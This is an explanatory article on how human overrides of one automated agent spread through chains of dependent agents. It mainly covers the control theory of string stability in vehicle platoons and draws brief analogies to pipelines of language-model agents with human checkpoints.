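# How human overrides of one automated agent spread through chains of dependent agents

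## What does a human override do to a chain of automated agents?

Automated agents often work in chains. A car on cruise control sets its speed by the car in front, and a language model that writes a market report works from figures that another model extracted. A person overrides an agent in such a chain by replacing, stopping or correcting what it is doing. The effects usually spread to dependent agents, which act on the output or motion of the agent that changed. Their reactions can shrink or grow along the chain. Engineers have studied this problem in lines of vehicles since the 1950s. They want these lines to have string stability, which means that disturbances stay bounded however long the chain is. The problem now also arises in companies' chains of AI agents, where people step in partway.

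### Two overrides, step by step

In a hypothetical example, eight cars travel along a motorway at 100 km/h as a platoon, a line in which every car behind the leader follows automatically. Each of the seven followers uses adaptive cruise control (ACC), which measures the distance to the car in front with on-board sensors such as radar and controls the throttle and brakes to hold a set gap. The driver of the third car sees standing water, brakes to 70 km/h and then settles at 80 km/h. Her override is a takeover because she has resumed manual control.

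Cars one and two drive on, because their controls don't depend on the driver of car three. Car four doesn't slow immediately, because its radar has to register that the gap is closing, its software has to turn the readings into a command, and its brakes have to take effect. It is still doing close to 100 km/h during this delay, so it loses part of its gap. To regain it, car four may have to go slower than she did, say 68 km/h. Car five then has to respond to a bigger dip in speed than car four did. If every car dips a fifth further below 80 km/h than the car ahead, car eight slows to about 55 km/h, although the driver of car three never went below 70. If every dip is a fifth smaller than the last, car eight slows only to 77 km/h and its passengers hardly notice.

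These outcomes differ because of the gain, which is the size of a deviation at one agent divided by its size at the agent before it. The gain is 1.2 in the bad platoon and 0.8 in the good one. Some platoons also use cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), in which a car uses data sent by radio from other vehicles as well as its own sensors, so car four could start to brake before its radar detected anything.

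Suppose an editor at a financial newsletter oversees five language-model agents in a pipeline, where each agent works on the output of earlier ones. A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another's input. The first agent collects the accounts of twelve companies. The second extracts their revenues into a table, the third computes growth rates and ranks the companies, the fourth writes a commentary, and the fifth lays out the newsletter and emails it. The editor opens the table, sees that the second agent copied last year's revenue for one company, and types in the right number.

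If the third agent has not started, the change causes only a short delay. If all five have finished, the old figure has already been used in a growth rate, a ranking and a paragraph of commentary, and sent to several thousand inboxes. Software for building pipelines can restart from a saved point with the altered data. According to LangChain's *Use time-travel*, a documentation page for the agent framework LangGraph, the steps before that point keep their saved results, while the steps after it run again, including their calls to language models and outside services. The first agent's work is therefore kept, while the third agent recomputes the growth rate, and four companies change places in the ranking. The fourth rewrites its commentary, and since a language model rarely produces the same text twice, the paragraphs on companies unaffected by the error may change too. The fifth sends a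 second newsletter unless someone has prevented it. If nobody restarts the later steps, the ranking below the corrected table stays wrong.

Changing one cell has changed a dozen paragraphs. Whether that is a gain above 1 depends on what is being counted, because a pipeline has no natural unit like km/h for speed. Nobody appears to have measured how a human override grows or shrinks along a chain of language models.

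### Stopping, taking over, correcting

The driver replaced the automation, while the editor left the second agent in place and changed its output. Either could instead have switched the agent off. These three kinds of override affect the agents later in the chain quite differently.

When a human stops an agent, the agents that depend on it get nothing new from it. A car whose driver cancels cruise control and touches no pedal slows down by drag, and the car behind it reacts to that. A pipeline agent whose input never arrives needs a rule for how long to wait. A takeover keeps the input coming, but from a source that behaves differently. A human foot is less regular than a controller, and an editor who rebuilds a table by hand may leave out a column that a later agent needs. A correction changes one thing and lets the agent carry on, as when a driver lowers the set speed and leaves cruise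 control engaged.

In software, corrections seem to be the most common kind of override. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In 32% of them, the person wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, which are reasons to stop it. In 7%, the person wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code. A language model classified the reasons, so the exact shares may be somewhat off, but the gap between 32% and 7% is wide.

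### What should die out and what should arrive

An override causes a disturbance down the chain, which is any unplanned deviation in dependent agents, such as extra braking, delay or repeated work. Often it also sends a correction, which is the information that the person meant to pass on and that dependent agents should adopt. On the motorway, the correction is the new speed of 80 km/h, and the disturbance is every dip below it. In the newsletter, the correction is the right revenue figure and whatever actually follows from it, including the new ranking. The reworded paragraphs about unaffected companies and the second email are disturbance.

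A good chain lets the disturbance die out and the correction arrive intact. It is easy to achieve one at the expense of the other. The simplest way to damp disturbances is to make every agent respond less, but in the limit this makes the chain stable and useless, because the agents ignore corrections too. In the newsletter example, the third agent would keep computing from a stored copy of the old table. In the road example, car four would run into car three.

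*String stability of interconnected systems* (Darbha, 1997) describes a scheme proposed by Wilkie in which each car follows an imaginary cell that moves along the road, regardless of what the cars around it do. One car's wobble cannot spread through such a line, but the other cars also won't respond when a driver brakes unless the roadside computers that run the cells detect the braking and shift the cells.

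Darbha's specification for a platoon guards against that kind of success. To deal with disturbances, it requires that spacing errors not grow from vehicle to vehicle. It also requires each car to be able to track the speed and acceleration of the car ahead with a bounded error, and to return to exactly the desired spacing once the platoon has settled, whatever the leader did. These tracking and spacing requirements ensure that a real change of speed reaches the last car. Peters Rivas (2015), in *Stability and String Stability Analysis of Formation Control Architectures for Platooning*, likewise requires a formation to reject disturbances and keep little or no error relative to the trajectory it is supposed to follow.

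In a calculation in Rothery's *Car Following Models*, a chapter on the theory of how drivers follow one another, the first of eleven cars slows by 7.5 metres per second, or 27 km/h. The fluctuations fade as they pass back through the line, while every car settles at the new speed, with a new spacing to match. The following cars have only one signal, the motion of the car ahead. In this calculation, duration separates a correction from a disturbance, because a lasting change of speed passes through in full and a brief dip is smoothed away.

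Some overrides carry no correction. If a driver brakes for a cardboard box and then returns to 100 km/h, car eight does best not to react. An override can also be mistaken. If the editor changes a figure that was right, a pipeline that faithfully passes on corrections will spread his error.

### Stable cars in an unstable line

An agent is stable on its own if it settles down after a disturbance. In a line of cars that are each stable in this sense, every car eventually settles, but the cars can swing too far before they do.

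Rothery distinguishes local stability, which concerns a car and the one directly behind it, from asymptotic stability, which concerns the whole line and is an older term for much the same idea as string stability. In his model, a driver speeds up or slows down in proportion to the difference in speed with the car ahead, after a fixed response time. The strength of the response multiplied by the response time gives a number, C, that determines how the cars behave. The gap between two cars settles as long as C stays below about 1.57. At C = 0.80 the gap swings a little and the swings soon die away, so anyone who tested only that pair would judge it stable.

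In a second example, nine of these cars drive in a line, 12 metres apart. The leader slows by 8 km/h over two seconds and speeds up again. The dip in speed grows as it moves back through the line, and about 24 seconds after the leader first braked, the gap between the seventh and eighth cars reaches zero. No car is faulty. All the followers use the same rule, which works well for two cars but fails for a line because the limit there is far stricter, around 0.5.

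In *Network Systems and String Stability*, Stüdli, Seron and Middleton (2017) show how the length of a string of vehicles affects its response to a disturbance. They give the first vehicle in a simulated string a sharp push and record how the last one responds. The peaks are much larger with 100 vehicles than with 5, although both strings come to rest. They contrast this with a different fault, in which a string becomes unstable once it has enough members and never comes to rest. A designer who checks only whether the system eventually settles will catch this instability but miss the larger peaks in long strings.

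Darbha wants the specification to hold for a platoon of any size, because otherwise the deviations could demand more than the engines and brakes can deliver. He concedes that any finite platoon of stable vehicles, which includes every real one, meets the formal definition. But deviations can grow quickly with length. At a gain of 1.2 per handoff, the three handoffs after the editor's change would multiply a deviation by about 1.7, which people might tolerate, while twenty handoffs would multiply it by about 38.

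The effect of a disturbance also depends on where it starts. Stüdli and colleagues simulate a string in which each vehicle reacts to the vehicle behind it as well as the one in front. A disturbance to the first vehicle reaches the last without growing as the string gets longer, but a disturbance to the last vehicle grows on its way to the first. Engineers define string stability in several ways, and this string meets one definition but fails another. If cars react in both directions, we can learn little from tests that only disturb the lead car about what happens when a driver overrides the automation by braking in the third car.

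### From traffic research to string stability

The first measurements were of human drivers. Chandler, Herman and Montroll (1958), in *Traffic Dynamics: Studies in Car Following*, found that drivers responded to a difference in speed after about 1.5 seconds, with a strength of about 0.37 per second. The product of these two numbers is roughly 0.56, which exceeds the limit of one half below which their theory predicted a long line of cars would be stable. They concluded that "driving is done on the verge of instability". Herman, Montroll and colleagues (1959), in *Traffic Dynamics: Analysis of Stability in Car Following*, derived separate stability criteria for a pair of cars and for a chain.

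Peters Rivas dates the mathematical study of automated platoons to a 1966 paper by Levine and Athans, who designed one optimal controller for an entire string of cars. Each car's control depended on the position and speed of all the others, and Darbha notes that this required a lot of data in a long string. Bender and Fenton in 1968, and Peppard and Gourishankar in 1972, let each car work from measurements of its nearest neighbours instead. This was far more practical, but it introduced unwanted behaviour. In 1974 Peppard informally defined string stability as a string's ability to weaken disturbances as they travel down it, and Chu wrote a formal definition the same year.

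D. Swaroop (the same person as Darbha) and his supervisor, Karl Hedrick, later extended string stability to an endless chain of systems with nonlinear dynamics in *String Stability of Interconnected Systems* (1996). Under their definition, if every member of the chain starts close to where it should be, every member stays close, no matter how many there are. The definition isn't limited to vehicles, but the proofs need equations for how each member behaves, and language models do not come with such equations.

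### Chains and people in 2026

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 public workflow templates for n8n, a platform on which users connect AI models to email, databases and other services. Language models mostly come in the middle of these workflows, where later steps use their output. Only 23% of the workflows form a simple line like the newsletter. Others branch and merge (22%), contain loops (19%) or consist of several separate parts (19%). A correction made just before a branch has to travel down more than one path, and a correction made in a loop can return to the step where it was made.

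Tang and colleagues found a human gate between a language model and an external action in only 2.78% of the workflows. A human gate is a check at a handoff where a person can hold, reject or correct an output. In 26.52% of the workflows, the model's output could reach an action such as sending a message with no check in between, and in 41.80% it passed only through automatic logic. One of the rare templates with a human gate sends a draft to an approver over Slack or email. Approval publishes the text, rejection sends it down a separate branch, and if no answer comes in time, the workflow escalates to a manager.

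These are templates, many of them probably demonstrations, so they don't show what happens when a company runs them. People may be much more involved in live use. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the actions its models took through its public interface had a human in the loop. The figures measure different things, since Anthropic counted any apparent human involvement and Tang and colleagues counted only an explicit approval step before an action.

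Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve less in advance and interrupt more often during the work. Newer users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions behind them. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. This shift matters for overrides because an approval usually comes before anything else has used the output, while an interruption in the middle of a run can come after other agents have already built on it. Anthropic notes that some multi-agent systems now work on their own for hours.

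Overrides are not rare, either. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of the Zafin AIOS agent system at work on two banking software platforms, counted every time a person had to steer, correct or guide the workflow. The average was 2.9 interventions per request and the median was 2. A request took 7.8 cycles of work on average, so people stepped in about once every two or three cycles. These figures are from one vendor's account of its own product.

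## When does a disturbance grow from one agent to the next?

In the motorway example, each car had a single gain, 1.2 or 0.8, for every disturbance. A real car's cruise control may smooth out a quick tap on the brakes but enlarge a slow swing in speed that lasts half a minute, so engineers work out a gain for each frequency. In a line of identical cars, a swing grows from car to car if the gain at its frequency is above 1. Whether any such frequency exists depends mostly on how late each car reacts and how much slack it has in the gap to the car ahead.

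### A bound that holds at any length

The usual formal definition goes back to Swaroop and Hedrick. Besselink and Johansson (2017), in *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons*, restate it for a leader and N followers. Let xᵢ(t) be the deviation of agent i from its intended state at time t, and choose any limit ε above zero. The chain is string stable if some tolerance δ above zero has the following property for every N:

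if |xᵢ(0)| < δ for every agent, then |xᵢ(t)| < ε for every agent at all later times.

The same δ has to work for chains of every length, which is impossible if the gain is above 1. Suppose the gain is 1.2, only the first agent starts at the wrong speed, and the last one must stay within 1 km/h of its intended speed. The first agent may then be off by 0.4 km/h with five handoffs, but by only 0.026 km/h with twenty. Each chain has some tolerance, but it shrinks towards zero as the chain gets longer. At a gain of 0.8, a tolerance of 1 km/h is enough for any length.

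This definition covers agents that start out of place and then run without interference. An override instead pushes on one agent, often mid-chain, while the chain is running. Besselink and Johansson therefore define disturbance string stability, which allows an outside disturbance on every vehicle. The largest deviation anywhere in the line must stay below the sum of two terms, one that depends on the largest starting deviation and fades with time, and one that depends on the largest outside disturbance. Neither term may depend on N, so an operator can add or remove vehicles without redoing the analysis. They prove that a platoon has this property if each vehicle is stable on its own and responds to the vehicle ahead with a gain strictly below 1.

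*Sufficient Conditions for String Stability* (Karafyllis, Theodosis and Papageorgiou, 2025) gives a version for chains of identical agents of any kind, as long as differential equations describe them. If influence travels in only one direction, a gain of at most 1 per agent is enough. If each agent responds to both its neighbours, it has a gain for each side, and the two must add up to less than 1, so each must be smaller than the gain allowed in a one-way chain.

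### Every agent, or only the last one

Requiring a gain below 1 at every agent is strict, and some engineers require only that the last agent deviate less than the first. *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes both forms. The strict form requires every vehicle to have a gain of at most 1 at every frequency. The end-to-end form, which the paper also calls weak string stability, allows a disturbance to grow inside the platoon as long as it has shrunk again by the time it reaches the end. Any platoon that meets the strict form also meets the end-to-end form.

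The difference matters for overrides because an end-to-end guarantee covers only disturbances that begin at the front. Suppose three followers have gains of 0.5, 1.3 and 1.2. If the leader slows by 10 km/h, they slow by 5, 6.5 and 7.8 km/h, so the line passes the end-to-end test. But if the driver of the first follower overrides her car's automation and slows by 10 km/h, the two cars behind her slow by 13 and 15.6 km/h. Only her car damped the disturbance, and her override bypassed that damping.

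The weak form is still useful in practice because one good agent can make up for many poor ones. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) describes a 2018 experiment in which 21 cars drove round a circular track and stop-and-go waves formed. When one car switched to a controller that kept a long time gap, the traffic became noticeably smoother.

### Why a constant distance always fails

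Suppose a car has to stay exactly 20 metres behind the one in front. If the car in front drops from 100 to 80 km/h and the follower reacts a second late, it ends up 5.6 metres too close. Under any control rule, it then has to drive below 80 km/h for a while to restore the gap, like car four in the motorway example.

Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004), in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings*, proved that under any linear controller, such errors grow at some frequency. (A controller is linear if doubling its input doubles its response.) They assume identical vehicles that all use the same control law, aim for a constant distance and measure only the gap in front.

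The proof uses the Laplace transform, which turns differential equations into algebra by replacing each quantity that varies in time with a function of a variable s. Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, gives the behaviour at frequency ω, in radians per second. Let Eᵢ be the spacing error of follower i, meaning its actual gap minus the desired one. The controller, K(s), turns this error into a throttle or brake command, and the vehicle, H(s), turns the command into a change of position. Car i therefore moves by H·K·Eᵢ, and the car ahead of it, if that is also a follower, moves by H·K·Eᵢ₋₁. The spacing error is the difference between these two movements:

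Eᵢ = H·K·Eᵢ₋₁ − H·K·Eᵢ

Collecting the Eᵢ terms gives

Eᵢ = T(s)·Eᵢ₋₁, where T(s) = H·K / (1 + H·K).

Each error is T times the previous one, so |T(jω)| is the gain at frequency ω.

At very low frequencies the gain is 1. A command sets a car's acceleration, and position is the double integral of acceleration, so H contains the factor 1/s². As s approaches zero, H·K grows without limit and T approaches 1. A correction, such as a permanent change of speed, therefore passes down the line in full. At very high frequencies T falls to zero, because a heavy car can't follow rapid commands.

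What happens in between follows from an integral that holds for any controller under which each car is stable:

∫₀^∞ ln|T(jω)| / ω² dω ≥ 0

The logarithm is positive where the gain is above 1 and negative where it is below 1. It is negative at high frequencies, so it must be positive somewhere else, or the total would be less than zero. Every such controller therefore amplifies disturbances at some frequency. Control engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the gain down at one frequency raises it at another. The division by ω² gives slow disturbances far more weight than fast ones, so a modest rise in gain at low frequencies can offset a large reduction at high ones.

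The first follower's error is S(s) times the leader's movement, where S = 1 − T, so the follower can track the leader closely only if S is small and T is near 1. That leaves little damping for the cars behind. A small T makes errors fade quickly along the line, but the first follower then tracks badly.

Seiler and colleagues work through an example with a simple vehicle and a standard controller. The gain peaks at 1.21 at a frequency ω of 0.93 radians per second, or one swing every 6.8 seconds. An error that swings at this rate is about 2.6 times as large after five steps and 6.7 times after ten. They also simulate six cars, 5 metres apart, whose leader accelerates from rest to 20 m/s (72 km/h) over 12 seconds. The cars farthest from the leader have the largest peak errors. Throttle and brake commands grow by the same factor T.

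Real cars differ from one another and do not behave exactly linearly. *String Instability in Classes of Linear Time Invariant Formation Control* (Middleton and Braslavsky, 2010) shows that errors still grow from car to car in mixed platoons if the controllers have bounded strength at high frequencies and the line must settle reasonably quickly. In one of the paper's examples, tuning each car's controller to its place in the line stops this growth, but the line settles very slowly and the average accumulated error grows with the square of the line's length. Nonlinear control or broadcasting the leader's position may avoid the problem.

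The same kind of growth occurs in chains without vehicles. Middleton and Braslavsky point to irrigation channels, where a series of gates controls the flow between pools, and to supply chains, where small changes in what customers buy become large swings in orders to suppliers. Economists call this the bullwhip effect.

### How a time gap helps

Most cruise control systems avoid the problem of keeping a constant distance by keeping a constant time gap instead, so the desired distance shrinks as the car slows. With a time gap of 1.5 seconds, it shrinks by 8.3 metres when the speed falls from 100 to 80 km/h. The follower that reacted a second late and lost 5.6 metres is therefore not too close, and it can slow to 80 km/h without dropping below that speed.

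If each car kept its time gap perfectly, any time gap would stop a disturbance from growing. Besselink and Johansson show that each car's position would then be a smoothed copy of the position of the car ahead, and smoothing shrinks every swing. With a perfect 1.5-second gap, the 6.8-second swing from Seiler's example would shrink by about 40% at each car. Real cars don't keep the gap perfectly because they take time to adjust.

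Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, use a simple model that includes this adjustment. A car's acceleration is

k₁·(gap − standstill distance − t·own speed) + k₂·(speed of car ahead − own speed),

where t is the time gap. The number k₁ sets how strongly the car responds to a wrong gap, and k₂ how strongly it responds to a difference in speed. From this follows the gain from one car's speed to the next:

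gain² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁t + k₂)²ω²)

For the gain to be at most 1, the top of this fraction must be no larger than the bottom. Multiplying out the bottom, cancelling what appears on both sides and dividing by ω² leaves

ω² + k₁·(k₁t² + 2k₂t − 2) ≥ 0.

The condition is hardest to meet when ω is close to zero, so slow swings are the dangerous ones. It holds at every frequency exactly when

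k₁t² + 2k₂t ≥ 2.

If t is zero, the left side is zero and the condition always fails, which agrees with Seiler's result for a constant distance. If k₂ is zero, the car reacts only to its gap, and the condition requires the time gap to be at least twice the time the car takes to adjust its speed. Korbmacher and colleagues give the same rule for a classic car-following model.

With k₁ = 0.2 per second squared, k₂ = 0.2 per second and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the left side is 1.05, about half the value required. The gain peaks at about 1.12, for swings with a period of about 21 seconds. Such a swing grows by only 12% per car, but after ten followers it is 3.2 times as large. Swings shorter than about 14 seconds fade. To damp all swings, the time gap has to rise to about 2.3 seconds.

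Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If each car is 5 metres long and keeps a 10-metre gap at a standstill, a lane at 100 km/h carries about 1,760 cars an hour with a 1.5-second gap and about 1,260 with a 2.3-second gap. Removing the instability through longer gaps alone would therefore cut the lane's capacity by nearly 30%. A 2.3-second gap is also slightly above the range in the international standard for ACC, which Korbmacher and colleagues give as 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

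The other remedy is to make each car respond more strongly. If k₁ and k₂ are both 0.5, a gap of about 1.24 seconds is enough to keep a disturbance from growing. When Gunter and colleagues simulate nine followers with these values and a gap of 0.75 seconds, the cars overshoot when the leader brakes and again when it speeds up. At 3.2 seconds, each car responds more smoothly than the one ahead. Trying to damp the chain by making each car respond less can therefore backfire here, because a car that responds weakly lets its gap drift further from the target and then has more to correct.

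But a strong response works only if it is also prompt. The calculation above leaves out sensor delay, and the stronger and later the response of Rothery's cars was, the closer they were to instability. Dutta, Abolfazli and Charalambous (2025), in *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning*, tested a controller on small laboratory robots that share data by radio. For that controller, the shortest safe time gap is proportional to the sum of the motor lag and the radio delay, so halving both would halve the gap.

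### Seven 2018 models on the road

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known test of commercial systems, though it is now dated. The team tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. Each car followed a lead car that changed speed according to a script, and the team recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving. They then fitted the model above, with a sensor delay added, to the recordings. All seven cars were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following settings.

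Even without the delay, the fitted values put k₁t² + 2k₂t between about 0.3 and 0.9, well short of the 2 required for stability. The longest following-distance setting roughly doubled or tripled the time gap in most of the cars, but all seven also responded more weakly to differences in speed at that setting, which reduced the benefit.

The team also put seven cars of one model in a line, all on the shortest setting, behind a computer-controlled leader. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the car ahead, and by the seventh car the 6 mph slowdown had grown to 25 mph (40 km/h). That took the last car below the minimum speed for its ACC, which disengaged and left the driver to take over.

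The disturbance grew from 6 to 25 mph over seven handoffs, or about 23% per car, which is slightly worse than the bad platoon in the motorway example. Much of this growth comes from sensor delay. With the model's fitted values, the gain peaks at about 1.28 with the fitted delay of 0.95 seconds, compared with about 1.13 with no delay.

Only this model was driven in a line. The results for the other six come from fitted equations, which seem to understate how much a disturbance grows. In a simulation of the same test, the last car slowed only to about 33 mph, while the real one fell below 25. The simulations also suggest large differences between models. With one sport utility vehicle on its shortest setting, an ACC disengaged in any platoon of more than four vehicles, while a hybrid hatchback had no disengagements in platoons of up to fifteen. The team didn't compare the cars with human drivers,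 and caution that ACC might still amplify disturbances less than people do.

A test of a short chain can also mislead in the other direction, by making an unstable system look stable. Gunter and colleagues studied a 2015 electric saloon and found that its longest following setting amplified only swings in speed that took longer than about 53 seconds, and the worst of these by less than 5% per car. They then simulated a long line of these cars behind a leader that braked sharply several times. The disturbance shrank over the first fifteen cars, but in lines of more than about thirty it began to grow again. A sharp dip in speed is a mixture of fast and slow swings. The fast ones, which made up most of the dip, faded first, leaving a slow one that was small at first but grew a little at every car.

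### More recent evidence

Later road tests mostly confirmed the finding. Korbmacher and colleagues review a 2020 study in which five cars from four manufacturers took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to react, about as long as the longest time gaps in the standard. In a 2021 study, several of the same researchers tested ten cars at a Hungarian proving ground and found the same instability. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that commercial ACC is not string stable because manufacturers tune it for a smooth, comfortable ride, which makes the cars slow to respond. The evidence on long time gaps is mixed. Longer settings promoted stability in one public database of ACC experiments, but all of Gunter's cars remained unstable at their longest setting.

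Automated driving doesn't have to be unstable, though. In 2023 the CIRCLES project put 100 cars with specially designed controllers into real traffic. Korbmacher and colleagues report that one of the controllers, trained by reinforcement learning, improved traffic flow and reduced stop-and-go waves.

The newest estimates of growth per car are smaller, but the growth still compounds along a line of vehicles. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, fitted a car-following model to recorded trajectories of human-driven and automated vehicles and calculated how disturbances would pass through lines of 100 vehicles. Most vehicles passed on a disturbance at close to the size they received it. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), however, in the worst mixes of vehicles, about one line in twenty amplified a disturbance by a factor of nearly 3.5 or more, which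 requires average growth of just over 1% per vehicle. The corresponding factor was about 1.4 at 20 m/s and below 1.05 at 30 m/s. These figures are calculated from fitted behaviour, and some of the recordings come from data sets published in 2020 and 2021, so they may not describe the latest vehicles.

Disturbances grew most where many automated vehicles drove in a row. Similar vehicles tend to amplify the same slow frequencies, so their gains multiply, while mixing different vehicles in the line partly interrupts the growth. Surprisingly, the automated vehicles amplified disturbances even though they kept longer time gaps than human drivers at 10 m/s, which reduced road capacity. A likely reason is that, in the fitted model, they also accelerated and braked more gently. Gunter's cars showed the same pattern at their longest gap settings.

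Human drivers are not much better at keeping a disturbance from growing. *NOVA* (2026) used symbolic regression, a search for formulas that fit data, to derive a rule for how human drivers follow one another. Under this rule, each driver enlarges a 90-second swing in speed by only 0.65%, but after twenty vehicles the swing is 1.14 times as large.

A line like this is unstable by the formal definition because the growth has no limit as the line gets longer. Middleton and Braslavsky accept, however, that a designer who knows the line's maximum length may be able to tolerate slow growth. Over seven handoffs, a disturbance grows by about 9% at the rate implied by Lyu's worst cases, which few passengers would notice, but more than quadruples at the rate of Gunter's seven followers.

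## What changes when agents receive information from further along the chain?

The disturbances described so far mostly start at the front of the line. Overrides usually start further back, because any of the eight drivers in the motorway platoon can brake and seven of them are behind the leading car. The effect on the cars behind the braking car depends on where their information comes from. If they measure only the car ahead, the braking passes from car to car. If they also receive radio data from the leader, which is still travelling at 100 km/h, the two signals conflict.

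### An override in the middle of the line

The second half of Seiler and colleagues' paper covers disturbances that act on any car. Dᵢ is a push on car i, added to its controller's command. A driver who takes over replaces that command, but some value of Dᵢ would have produced the same motion, so the algebra still applies.

Let M be the distance by which the override moves car i from where it would otherwise have been. Each car behind moves T times as far as the car ahead of it, where T is the frequency-dependent gain from before. Car i+1 therefore moves by T·M and car i+2 by T²·M. Each gap changes by the difference between two neighbouring movements:

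gap directly behind the overridden car: (1 − T)·M

gap k places further back: Tᵏ·(1 − T)·M

As with the first follower behind the leader, a T near 1 keeps the first gap steady but passes the movement on, while a T near 0 stops the movement but lets that gap change.

When cars measure only the distance to the car ahead, T exceeds 1 at some frequency, and disturbances at that frequency affect later gaps more than earlier ones. An override doesn't affect the cars in front of it. In a chain of eight cars, the disturbance from an override in car three can grow through the five cars behind it, while one from car seven can reach only car eight.

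### Adding the leader's position

Seiler and colleagues then let every car receive the leader's position by radio. Each controller adds two terms, one for the error in the gap ahead (with strength Kₚ) and one for the error in the distance to the leader (with strength Kₗ). The gain becomes

T = H·Kₚ / (1 + H·(Kₚ + Kₗ)).

T no longer has to approach 1 for slow changes, so the integral result that made amplification unavoidable no longer applies. In the example, each of the two terms has half the original controller's strength, which halves T at every frequency and lowers the peak gain from 1.21 to 0.605. At the peak frequency, an error five gaps further back is 8% of its original size, instead of 2.6 times as large.

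They also prove that if the peak of T is below 1, the combined effect of disturbances on all the cars stays under a fixed limit, however long the platoon is. In the example, the gain from all disturbances to all gaps stays below 1.4 with up to ten followers.

Simulations had already shown the benefit for disturbances at the front. Hedrick and Swaroop (1994), in *Dynamic Coupling in Vehicles Under Automatic Control*, simulated five cars whose leader changed speed. Without data from the leader, the largest spacing errors grew along the line, and a signal lag of 0.05 seconds made the growth worse. When the leader broadcast its speed and acceleration, the errors shrank from car to car, even with the lag. According to the review by Stüdli and colleagues, a platoon that uses the leader's speed can stay string stable even if the broadcast reaches each successive car later, as long as the delay grows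 in proportion to the car's place in the line.

The leader's broadcast gives every car an early and accurate warning when the leader brakes. But it doesn't include braking by the driver of car three, so it draws the cars behind her towards a speed that is now too high.

In the extreme case, where cars follow only the leader, Kₚ and T are zero and no disturbance spreads, as in Wilkie's scheme of moving cells. But the car behind the overridden car doesn't react to it, so the gap between them changes by the whole of M. Seiler and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between disturbance propagation and safety, and offer the equal split as a compromise.

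### The driver brakes while the leader drives on

In the motorway example, the driver of car three ends up at 80 km/h while the leader continues at 100. Suppose the automated cars try to hold a constant gap of 20 metres. The table gives the speeds, in km/h, that the cars would tend towards under five linear control rules. The calculation is illustrative and leaves out emergency braking.

| What each automated car follows | Car 2 | Car 3 (driver) | Car 4 | Car 5 | Car 6 |
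|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| The leader only | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The car ahead and the leader equally | 100 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 97.5 |
| The two cars ahead equally | 100 | 80 | 90 | 85 | 87.5 |
| The cars ahead and behind equally | 90 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If the cars follow only the leader, car four closes on car three at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, and covers the 20-metre gap in less than four seconds. Car five and the cars behind it travel smoothly until then. If the cars give equal weight to the leader and the car ahead, car four slows to 90 km/h, which roughly doubles the time to a collision, to about seven seconds.

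The equal split damps the correction along with the disturbance. For very slow changes, it lowers T from 1 to one half, so half of the driver's slowdown reaches car four and a quarter reaches car five. The proof that the effect of disturbances stays under a limit still holds, but only for disturbances of limited total size. It does not cover a driver who stays 20 km/h slower than the leader, because that driver falls further behind every second.

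One remedy would be for cars four to eight to treat car three as their leader from the moment of the takeover, so that the equal split helps them again. They would need a message from car three to do this, and until it arrived, only automatic emergency braking or the other drivers could prevent a crash. A language-model agent that reads both the original brief and the last agent's output may face a similar conflict once an editor has changed that output.

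### Listening to several cars ahead

Each car could use data from the r cars directly ahead of it instead of the leader's broadcast. In *Generalized String-Stability Criteria for Consensus Protocols*, Mudhangulla and Anubi (2026) analyse this for agents that steer towards agreement with their predecessors. They find that the gain for slow disturbances is 1/r, regardless of how the controllers are tuned or whether the agents match only positions or also speeds and accelerations. By their criterion, string stability is achievable only if r is at least 2. They assume identical agents with equal controller settings, a fixed pattern of links and perfect communication.

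The gain of 1/r applies only to the path from one predecessor to one follower. Each follower adds up r such paths, so if all its predecessors slow down together, it slows by the full amount. Mudhangulla and Anubi note that their test differs from the classical one, which compares each follower's movement with the leader's.

The two tests can disagree. With the settings from their simulations of agents that match position and speed, a car that follows only its immediate predecessor enlarges the worst slow swing by about 6%. When each car follows two predecessors, the worst swing still grows by about 2% per car along a long line, reaching about 1.6 times its original size after twenty cars instead of 3.5 times. Following a second predecessor helps a good deal, but a disturbance that starts mid-chain can still grow without limit as the line gets longer.

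A gain of 1/r also makes the car behind an override react less to it. In the table, car four gives equal weight to car three at 80 km/h and car two at 100, so it tends towards 90. With three predecessors it would tend towards 93. The extra information has the same drawback as the leader's broadcast, because it comes from cars ahead of the override, which have not slowed down.

In earlier work, *On Disturbance Propagation in Vehicular Platoons with Different Communication Ranges*, Wu, Zhang and Dimarogonas (2022) also found a gradual benefit with no threshold at two. They allow disturbances on every vehicle and derive an upper limit on the largest spacing error. For a given number of followers n, each using data from up to r vehicles ahead, the effect of disturbances on this limit scales with the square root of n/r, where n/r is first rounded up to a whole number. With 16 followers, using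 data from four vehicles ahead instead of one halves that effect. They too assume that messages arrive without delay.

Two impossibility results show the limits of local data. *About string stability of a vehicle chain with unidirectional controller* (Farnam and Sarlette, 2018) proves that if cars aim for a constant distance, adding the kind of communication used in CACC does not make a linear controller string stable. *Towards a comprehensive impossibility result for string stability* (Farnam and Sarlette, 2018) extends this to nonlinear controllers that exchange data with a few cars ahead and behind, provided that all cars use the same rule and measure only relative distances and speeds.

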